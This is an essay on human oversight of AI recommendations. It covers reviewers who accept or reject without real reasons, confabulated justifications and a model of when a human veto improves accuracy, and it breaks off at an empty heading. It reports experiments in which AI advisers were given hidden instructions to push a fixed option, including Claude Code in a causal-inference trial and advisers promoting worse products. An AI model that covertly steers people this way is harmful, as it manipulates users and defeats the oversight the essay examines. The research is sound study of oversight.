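# Human oversight of AI recommendations that users accept or reject without being able to justify the choice

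## Having the final say without having a reason

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. In much oversight of AI, the system proposes an option and a person accepts or rejects it. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed over 100 papers on decisions people make with AI assistance, including decisions about bail, loans, cancer images and calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Organisations tend to keep a person in charge where full automation looks too dangerous and unaided human judgment too inaccurate.

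The person who makes the final decision on an AI recommendation may have no reason for accepting or rejecting it, or may later give a reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

### The discharge case

In a hypothetical hospital, a system reviews the records of all inpatients each morning. It recommends that a 74-year-old woman, four days into treatment for pneumonia, be discharged today. The screen shows two factors in favour (no fever for 48 hours, normal oxygen level at rest) and one against (she lives alone). Below them are two buttons, accept and reject, and she goes home only if the ward doctor presses accept.

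The record does not show how her oxygen level holds up when she walks. Suppose it stays normal in the "accepts" column below, so discharge is right, and falls sharply in the "rejects" column, so discharge is wrong.

| Doctor | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Abel checks the case | He walks the patient down the corridor, measures her oxygen and learns that a niece has moved in with her. All is well. | He does the same, and her oxygen falls. |
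| Dr Bell has no reason | This is the thirtieth recommendation of the morning. He presses accept, as he did for the other 29. | He feels uneasy and cannot connect the feeling with anything about the patient. |
| Dr Chan repeats the system's reason | She writes "no fever, oxygen normal" from the screen and does not open the chart. | She writes "lives alone" from the screen and does not ask the patient, who would have mentioned the niece. |
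| Dr Dunn states a reason that did not move her | She has read the chart and writes "stable, help at home". She accepted because the ward needs the bed by noon. | She writes "still weak, needs physiotherapy", which is true. She rejected because the discharge paperwork would have kept her past the end of her shift. |

All eight decisions are right, but only Dr Abel's would have changed if the patient's condition had been different. No one could tell this from the hospital's log, which stores the button pressed and a line of text.

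A *recommendation* is a single option that an AI system proposes and that takes effect only if a person, the *reviewer*, accepts it. A *ground* is a consideration about the case that counts for or against the recommendation, such as the fall in oxygen. A *justification* consists of the grounds that the reviewer can state for her choice and that someone else can check. An *explanation* is information from the system about why it recommends that option.

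The explanation for a recommendation is often also a ground for following it, as with "no fever for 48 hours", but not always. If patients from one ward rarely return to hospital, a system might give weight to the ward, and an accurate explanation would mention it, but the ward would hardly be a ground for sending this woman home.

Of the four doctors, only Dr Bell has no justification at all. Dr Chan can give reasons that a colleague could check, but she has not checked them herself, so her note adds nothing to what the screen already showed. When she rejects a recommendation, the reason she gives is false. Dr Dunn's justification would hold up under any check, but it played no part in her choice.

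### What moved the doctor and what would justify her

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons someone acts on. In its example, a finance minister has a normative reason to tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. She may know that the tax will reduce child obesity, but that is not why she introduces it. A person can also believe she has two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. Dr Dunn therefore need not be lying about the patient when she writes "stable, help at home", even if that is not the reason she acted on.

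Other reasons merely explain a choice. Dr Bell may have pressed accept because he was tired after thirty recommendations in a morning, but he did not count his tiredness as a reason for discharge.

Dr Chan's case is harder to classify. She does act on a consideration, and when she accepts, the consideration is true. Some philosophers hold that this is not enough, because a fact can guide an agent only if she knows it. Someone who leaves at five because a stopped clock happens to show the right time is on time by luck. Whether Dr Chan resembles that person depends on how reliable the screen is and what she knows about its reliability.

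Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) extend the idea of motivating reasons to AI systems in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They count information as a system's motivating reason if it actually contributed to the recommendation, even if the information is false or doesn't favour the action. The system doesn't have to be aware of it. In their view, a good explanation reports these reasons and leaves out any invented afterwards.

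The same demand is hard to enforce on people, because an observer sees the stated reason and the choice but not the link between them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used a trial with professional analysts, described in the next section, to study how often the link is missing.

### Why the right to overrule does not give control

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Shareholders have formal authority over the board, but top executives may dominate the board in practice, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

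Their model has a superior and a subordinate who look for a project. With probability *E* the superior learns enough to judge for herself, at a cost in effort *g(E)* that rises ever more steeply. With probability *e* the subordinate learns enough to know which project he prefers. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she takes his proposal, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his preferences fit hers. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

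*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g(E)*.

The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. The superior could always overrule him, but she knows nothing that would let her choose better, so she accepts his proposal "by fear of picking a worse alternative".

In the model, the superior puts more effort into checking until the burden of a little more equals its benefit, (1 − *αe*)*B*. Take *α* = 0.95 as an illustration. If the subordinate is informed half the time, the marginal benefit of checking is 0.525*B*. If he is informed nine times in ten, it falls to 0.145*B*, a little over a quarter as much. It is therefore reasonable for the superior to check a well-informed, like-minded subordinate less.

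If the ward doctor is the superior and the discharge system is the subordinate, the fit *α* depends on how closely the target the builders chose, such as a low readmission rate, matches what is good for the patient. Aghion and Tirole's causes of lost control readily apply here. A superior who oversees too many activities has no time to learn about each and endorses many poor projects against her will. Urgency has the same effect. For example, outside members of a thesis jury who first get involved when they receive the thesis usually have to pass it.

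In Aghion and Tirole's model of the firm, a superior's loss of control has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects to be left alone puts more effort into finding good projects. They conclude that even the best organisation runs with some overload. This benefit does not extend to a discharge system, which does not search harder when the doctor is busy, so a hospital that overloads its doctors saves their time but gets no extra initiative.

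AI systems can also gain real authority for reasons that have little to do with workload. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain it even where managers keep the formal sign-off. The discharge screen, for example, offers only today or not today, when Dr Abel might have preferred tomorrow with a visiting nurse. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) adds that users who see a system perform well may begin to defer to it, which creates an informal hierarchy.

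*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns research teams, offers a standard for judging whether the doctor's approval is more than a formality. The approver must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and have real power to override or escalate. The reject button meets only the last of these requirements, and only if the ward acts on the rejection.

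### Relying on a system too much or too little

Researchers usually judge reviewers by outcomes. They call accepting a wrong recommendation *overreliance*, rejecting a right one *underreliance*, and accepting right recommendations while rejecting wrong ones *appropriate reliance*.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

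The outcome measures do not record whether the reviewer had a reason for the decision. Suppose the discharge system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and Dr Bell accepts every recommendation. He decides correctly 95 times, which looks good, but he overrelies on the system in all five cases where the hospital needed him to correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assesses oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure Dr Bell contributes nothing, since the same patients would have gone home without his review.

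All three reliance terms apply only when there is a right answer, but many decisions are *judgment calls*, which have more than one defensible answer. If the patient's oxygen had dipped only slightly, two competent doctors might well have disagreed about sending her home, and nobody could have said that either relied too much or too little on the AI. A colleague would then have had to assess the decision almost entirely by its grounds.

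### Who needs the justification

A reviewer most needs to know the system's reasons when she disagrees with it. Baum and colleagues describe a human resources manager, Herbert, who ranks an applicant, April, among his top three, while the system leaves her off its own list of three without explaining why. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. The system may have a bug or be biased against Black women like April, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his decision is arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her. He also cannot dismiss such cases as rare exceptions, because a recommendation can improve his decisions only when it differs from what he would have decided without it.

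Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert can sometimes go by track records and side with whichever of the two has been right more often. But the records may be equally good, and in hiring it is hard to establish what a good record would be, since nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. A hospital can at least count how many discharged patients come back.

For the affected person, the issue is whether anyone can answer for what happened. Baum and colleagues argue that if April suffers discrimination, her position differs from that of someone harmed by a natural disaster, because people built and used the system and she may reasonably want one of them to admit the wrong, apologise and make amends. A patient who returns to hospital two days after discharge can ask Dr Abel why he sent her home and dispute his answer. Dr Bell has no reason to give her, and Dr Dunn would give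 one that did not decide her case, so refuting it would leave the actual basis for the decision unchallenged.

The hospital also wants to learn from rejections. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people review many cases and recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. Systemic oversight depends on knowing why doctors overrode the system. Dr Bell's rejections add noise. Dr Chan's feed the system's own factors back to its builders as if a doctor had confirmed them. Dr Dunn's may do the most damage because her notes are accurate and plausible. An engineer who reads enough of them could make the system more cautious about weak patients, when the actual problem was the paperwork.

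Finally, when a fully automated system does harm, there may be nobody who can properly be held responsible, which is called a *responsibility gap*. Baum and colleagues favour having a human make the decision, but they add that her presence is not enough. An agent is morally responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the relevant description (the *epistemic condition*). A woman who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Likewise, if Herbert follows a biased recommendation without any sign of the bias, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

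Dr Bell is more to blame, because he could have walked the patient down the corridor, and people can be at fault for their own ignorance. But if the hospital gave him 90 seconds per patient, much of that blame moves to the hospital. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control, where people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* notes that operators can end up with a disproportionate share of responsibility for failures, while providers keep more influence than they acknowledge. A later section covers what the law demands of the person who signs off.

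### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person needs to meet to do that.

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
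- *Self-control*: she can decide for any available course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do what her role requires.

An overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, each to a degree that depends on the context. The first three together make her morally responsible, so the authors summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

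Lacking a reason is first a failure of epistemic access. Dr Bell does not know whether the patient is fit to leave, and Dr Chan knows only what the screen shows. But the underlying cause may be different. If Dr Bell is exhausted, he has lost self-control first, and his knowledge as a result. Dr Dunn knows the chart well, but her intention fails because she is supposed to both guard against unsafe discharges and free beds. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of role conflict among the obstacles to oversight. A clearer explanation on the screen might help Dr Chan but would not resolve Dr Dunn's conflict.

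None of the four conditions requires the overseer to be able to state her reasons. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would have injured someone, as exercising real oversight. A justification is better understood as evidence for other people that the overseer had epistemic access, and having to provide one may make her look more carefully. But overseers who must report each override and expect to have no good explanation may let the system's output stand. A hospital that asked for written reasons only for rejections would push Dr Bell towards accepting the recommendation, even on the day his unease was right.

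## How people choose, and the reasons they give afterwards

A reviewer who has not examined the case still has to accept or reject the AI's recommendation. Psychologists know a good deal about what influences that choice, because since the 1970s they have tested how people respond to estimates, advice and irrelevant numbers. They have also asked people to explain their choices afterwards, and the explanations are often wrong.

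### Accepting without checking

What people choose depends a lot on whether they see the recommendation before or after the evidence. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. They called this effect *anchoring*, in which people start from the first figure they see and adjust it too little.

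In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in the AI-written summaries that Amazon places above its customer reviews. They edited the summaries for four products, including a camera and a dog leash, into positive and negative versions that covered the same features. The 278 participants read the product description, then the summary and four customer reviews in either order, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. According to the regression estimates, a summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and by about 0.4 when it came after them. When shown first, negative summaries lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while positive ones raised them by only 0.3.

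The customer reviews had about as much influence when participants read them second as when they read them first, which is evidence against the idea that whatever comes second has less room to change people's minds. When the summary and reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. The study tested summaries rather than recommendations, and the task was buying a dog leash for a friend, not making a medical decision. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for oversight because it suggests that the underlying evidence can change the first impression an AI system gives, if people read that evidence. The discharge screen shows the recommendation first and makes opening the chart optional.

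People also accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, according to earlier work that Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) review in *Annie, Are You Okay?* Their own experiment shows how an AI system can make the same advice fit better. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, each presented with a case for and a case against investing. The participants then discussed the stocks with an AI system that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and ranked them again. For half of them, the system framed its arguments around their demographic details and values, while keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same. In this group, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the odds of a larger move towards the system's ranking were roughly twice as high. Matching the system's way of speaking to the participant's personality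 had no reliable effect.

Confident wording can have a similar effect. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Fluent and well-argued advice does not always change behaviour, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot or another person, or without advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often, yet donations were the same in all three groups. This may be because most people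 have some idea of how generous they want to be, whereas few have a settled view on anonymous pharmaceutical stocks.

The system's past record is the most defensible of these influences, because it is evidence about whether the recommendation is right. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed themselves both affected how far they trusted it. A doctor who accepts a recommendation because the last two hundred turned out well is reasoning soundly, but the record is the same for every patient, so it cannot help him find the ones the system has got wrong. A confidence score that varies from case to case could help with that. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, displaying one improved the match between people's trust and the model's reliability.

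### Rejecting without checking

A reviewer who has her own estimate can compare it with the system's. Rahman and colleagues note in their literature review that people often discount advice more heavily the further it lies from their own first judgment. This is sensible for someone whose estimates are usually close to the truth, because an answer far from hers is probably wrong. It is less sensible for people who overrate themselves. In one study cited in the review, participants who overestimated their own performance made too little use of an accurate AI system.

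In the stock experiment, though, the people whose first ranking was furthest from the system's moved furthest towards it. This is partly because someone who already agrees with the system has no room to move towards it. Oddly, these same people also rated the advice as less correct.

*Algorithm aversion* is the reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants made forecasts, for example of how well business students would do, and chose whether their pay should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. People who had seen how the model performed were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They had also seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the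 same mistakes. In a follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A reject button may similarly make people comfortable with a system, even if they never press it.

By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that lay people gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Their participants had not seen the algorithm fail, which partly reconciles the two findings. People seem to object more to algorithms they have seen make a mistake than to algorithms in general. Professional forecasters in the same research gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

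In one study that Rahman and colleagues cite, radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they relied on it just as much. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, others that an AI grading system had. The grade was always wrong. It was too harsh for exercises with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too generous for those with only one, which deserved a 2. The teachers then entered their own grade.

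When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.386 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had set the harsh one, and 1.586 points if they thought an AI system had. The paper reports a 22% increase, based on a regression estimate of 0.302 points, but the plain averages differ by about 14%. When the grade was too generous, the supposed grader made no detectable difference. The averages were 1.930 points for the colleague and 1.813 for the AI system, according to the news site Silicon Canals.

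So the teachers deferred more to the AI system only when it graded a student severely, even though they thought less of it than of the colleague. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a severe grade makes the grader look competent, and in their analysis the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability and responsibility account for more than half of the effect. But the teachers gave these ratings after entering their own grade. As Silicon Canals points out, someone who has just let a grade stand has a motive to think well of whoever set it.

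The task was also much easier than real marking, because anyone could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. This makes the result more troubling in one respect, because the teachers can hardly have lacked the information to see the error, yet they stopped well short of correcting it even when the grade was attributed to a colleague. Experience and confidence with technology did not obviously help either. The AI label had a significant effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who rated their technological literacy highly, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that these groups differ from the rest.

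### Why a stated reason can miss the cause

Doctors don't write in a hospital's log that they accepted a recommendation because they saw it before the chart, or because it was worded confidently. Many experiments suggest that they may not know these things influenced them, though they might also leave them out from embarrassment.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the classic paper on the reasons people give for their choices. In one of its studies, 52 people in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

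Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they made a choice, people look for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson reported that participants' accounts of what had influenced them closely resembled the guesses of people who had not taken part. On this view, people are often right about their reasons because the plausible cause is often the real one, but they have no better way of knowing it than anyone else.

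The stocking study does not rule out that the last pair people handled really did feel softer to them because it came last. If so, "it felt softer" would be a true report of the reason they acted on, and position would be the unnoticed cause of the feeling.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice the experimenter laid the photographs face down, and on some trials he slid the chosen one across and asked for the reason. In three of the fifteen pairs, he secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when every later expression of suspicion is counted. In most of the remaining trials they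 explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the woman they had rejected had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. They found hardly any difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices.

A reason that refers to the wrong face cannot have produced the choice, so the experiment shows that even a specific, confident explanation is weak evidence that the person chose for that reason. It does not show that all stated reasons are invented. The participants made quick choices about strangers' faces with nothing at stake, and a doctor who has spent ten minutes with a chart has much more to remember and report.

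A listing price can influence professionals' valuations too. For *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale sent estate agents and business students to inspect a house in Tucson, Arizona, with a thick packet of information about it. The packets differed only in the listing price, which the researchers had set at one of four levels between $65,900 and $83,900. The agents who saw the lowest price valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at about $75,200, a gap equal to 41% of the difference between the two listing prices. For the students, the figure was 48%.

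The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, according to the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, and they differed from the students mainly in what they said afterwards. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them. The agents largely denied it and pointed to the features of the house, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. Considering the listing price can be reasonable, since it carries some information in a real market. But a manager who read the agents' explanations would have looked for errors in the factors they cited and overlooked the influence of the listing price.

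People's reports of how much AI influenced them are similarly unreliable, though not worthless. In the Amazon experiment, participants consistently ranked the customer reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though a summary sometimes influenced them more. In the stock experiment, people who received personalised advice correctly reported feeling more influenced. But they didn't rate the system as any more correct, trustworthy or intelligent than the other participants did, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which a system gave biased advice on a classification task. People who accepted more of the biased advice also reported having followed the system more, with a correlation of 0.49, so the reports account for roughly a quarter of the variation in behaviour.

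Users' belief that a system helped them is a particularly poor sign that it did. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues (2026) gave some of their AI advisers a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, such as a fitness tracker that locks the buyer into a subscription. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the odds of participants preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two kinds of adviser with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

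### The Anthropic trial

A trial that Herdağdelen and colleagues published in October 2026 examined these issues together in professional work. Anthropic employed two of the three authors and supported the third through its fellowship programme, and the trial studied the company's own AI coding agent, Claude Code. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment.

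Each participant spent about an hour as the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board would consider the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%. Farms had chosen whether to enrol, so the enrolled farms might have done better anyway, and the analyst had to find a fair comparison. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five judgment calls the work involved.

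| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust the level of output for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Every farm equally |
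| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press report, describes an experiment in which a coin flip determined which option an AI agent would favour for each participant and each decision. A hidden instruction told the agent to argue for that option, but to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. No participant guessed that the agent's preferences had been set in advance.

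On the four analytical decisions, participants went with the agent's side 86% of the time. Chance would have produced 50%, because a coin decides which side that is. This does not mean that the agent determined 86% of the choices, since some participants would have picked its option anyway. Suppose that a share *d* of choices follows the agent whichever side it takes, and that the rest do not depend on the agent at all. The rest will then match the coin half the time, so

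*d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86,

which gives *d* = 0.72. That is also the effect the authors report: a given option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. If a few contrary participants chose against the agent on principle, the share that followed it must have been higher still.

KIberblick reports that even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, and estimates the effect of that disagreement at 53 percentage points. In 77% of decisions, though, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

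The agent had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, and recommendations that contradicted the participant's own estimate rose by 23 points, but neither increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.069 and *p* = 0.110). With 50 people making one recommendation each, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so these figures do not show that the experts chose their final recommendations independently of the agent.

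The earlier decisions had settled much of the matter by then. In an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent took on those four decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Four coin flips can fit 50 outcomes fairly well by luck, so the 82% needs replication. The mechanism is clear, though, because the choice of measure, farms and weights shifts the estimated benefit above or below the board's threshold. An analyst who resists the agent's advice about the rollout may therefore be relying on an estimate that the agent's earlier advice produced.

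When Herdağdelen and colleagues questioned them afterwards, the analysts could usually recall what they had decided, and just over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No card trick was involved here, but the analysts' accounts mostly left out how they had come to their choices.

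Working with the agent also had large benefits. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI contained serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips decided only which side the agent took, so the comparison between working with and without AI was not randomized. But if the figures are roughly right, telling analysts to work alone would be a poor remedy. They would make their own judgment calls but get more of the calculations wrong.

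The authors registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters little for the 72-point effect, which no plausible choice of analysis would erase, but it matters more for results near the threshold of significance. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. They all worked on one task with synthetic data.

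The agent's hidden instruction to argue for one side is a more serious limitation. An ordinary agent has no such instruction, and may argue less forcefully or present both options. It does still have preferences. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it wasn't assigned a side. The trial therefore measures how far experts follow an agent that argues for a position, but not how often agents do so in everyday use.

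### Does it matter where a reason came from?

Suppose the agent tells an analyst that yield per hectare is the better measure because the cooperative's members are short of land. She thinks this over, agrees and writes it in her report. She now has a reason that is about the case, even though the agent supplied it. People get most of their good reasons from teachers, colleagues and books, and nobody says a doctor lacks reasons because they came from a textbook. An honest argument about land is relevant to how productivity should be measured, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, which has no bearing on how many African countries there are. If the argument's influence on her counted as a bias, so would the influence of every argument that persuades someone.

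The 15% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. A competent analyst asked to *justify* a choice talks about hectares and costs. She doesn't say who first brought up the hectares, because that explains how she reached her decision but doesn't support it. She would probably leave out a human colleague too, but the trial had no comparison group that worked with one.

The objection is right that borrowed reasons can be real reasons, but a reason to measure yield per hectare is not yet a reason to measure it *rather than* yield per unit of cost. For that, the analyst also needs to know the case for the alternative and why it is weaker here. In the trial, the agent influenced people by "making the case for only one option", and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. If the coin had landed the other way, many of the same people would presumably have written up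 the opposite choice, using the opposite arguments. Those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

When an analyst has to make a single choice between equally good options, letting a coin decide is harmless. Here both options were defensible, but they had different consequences, as the final recommendations suggest. A cooperative hires an analyst partly so that her experience, and some sense of what its members care about, will settle the questions that the data leave open, but in most of these decisions a coin settled them.

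Herdağdelen and colleagues say that participants may have been persuaded or may merely have gone along. Random assignment separates the agent's influence from what participants would have preferred anyway, which is valuable because the two are very hard to tell apart in ordinary work, but it cannot separate persuasion from compliance. An analyst who weighed the agent's argument and learned something from it makes the same choice, and may give the same reason, as one who, like Dr Chan, wanted to get on with the task and copied the argument later when asked for a reason. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a view nor asked for alternatives, which suggests a fair amount of compliance, although some of them may have been convinced without saying so.

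Nor does the trial show how much of the effect came from the arguments at all. The agent usually spoke first, it gave reasons, and it was fluent and good at the rest of the job, any of which might have been enough. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary them separately. One group could work with an agent that states a preference and gives no argument, and another with an agent that waits until the analyst has committed herself. If a bare preference moved people as far as a reasoned one, the arguments in their reports would be decoration. Researchers could also present the case for the other side at the end and see who could answer it. (Giving people both cases from the start is a remedy that a later section takes up.)

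Even if every analyst had been persuaded, someone reading several of their reports could mistake their agreement for independent evidence. When fifty analysts reach the same conclusion independently, their agreement is evidence that the conclusion does not depend on one person's assumptions. But if they all consulted an agent that makes the same five choices nine times out of ten, their agreement mostly reflects the agent's assumptions. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus. Readers would struggle to detect it from the reports, because each would contain a sound argument and hardly any would mention the agent.

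## When a human veto improves the outcome

A reviewer's veto may improve decisions even if her stated reasons are borrowed or mistaken. To improve them, she has to catch enough wrong recommendations to make up for the right ones she rejects. The number she needs to catch depends on how good the system is.

### The basic condition

Let *p* be the probability that a recommendation is right. The reviewer rejects wrong recommendations at rate *d* and right ones at rate *f*. If she rejects a right recommendation, the final decision is wrong. If she rejects a wrong one, her replacement is right with probability *c*. With two options, *c* is 1 because the other option must be right. With more options it is usually lower, since a doctor who rejects one wrong drug may pick another.

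The final decision is right if the reviewer accepts a right recommendation or successfully replaces a wrong one:

accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*dc*.

A reviewer who accepts everything scores *p*. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call this kind of baseline the *AI floor*, meaning the success rate of someone who just passes on the AI's output. The veto beats the floor only if

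(1 − *p*)*dc* > *pf*.

The left side is the share of all cases that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that she changes from right to wrong. Suppose there are two options (*c* = 1) and she catches half of the wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.5).

| System right (*p*) | Right recommendations rejected (*f*) | Accuracy without veto | Accuracy with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 90.5% |
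| 90% | 10% | 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 5% | 99% | 94.55% |

In the last row, 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer corrects five of them and wrongly rejects about 50 of the 990 that are right. She is as perceptive as the reviewer in the first row, but the system is better, so she has fewer errors to correct and more right recommendations to reject. Rearranging the condition gives *dc*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*). For her vetoes to improve the outcome overall, she must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to reject a right one at *p* = 0.9, and more than 99 times as likely at *p* = 0.99. If a hospital upgrades its discharge system and changes nothing else, a reviewer who used to improve outcomes can start to make them worse.

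A reviewer who rejects at random has *d* = *f*. If she rejects a share *r* of all recommendations and *c* = 1, accuracy is *p* − *r*(2*p* − 1), which is below *p* whenever the system is right more than half the time. With *p* = 0.9, rejecting a random tenth of recommendations lowers accuracy to 82%. General scepticism therefore doesn't help, and the reviewer needs information that separates wrong recommendations from right ones, such as the patient's oxygen level while walking or knowledge of the kinds of patient the system tends to misjudge. She can meet the condition without being able to say what the information is. If Dr Bell's unease came ten times as often with wrong recommendations as with right ones, acting on it would improve accuracy at *p* = 0.9 but not at *p* = 0.99.

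The formula gives every error the same weight, which is rarely realistic. Suppose that sending home a patient who should have stayed is ten times as bad as keeping one who could have left. In the last row of the table, the five corrected discharges then count as 50 and the needless extra stays as 49.5, so the veto roughly breaks even. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time.

### Sensitivity and threshold

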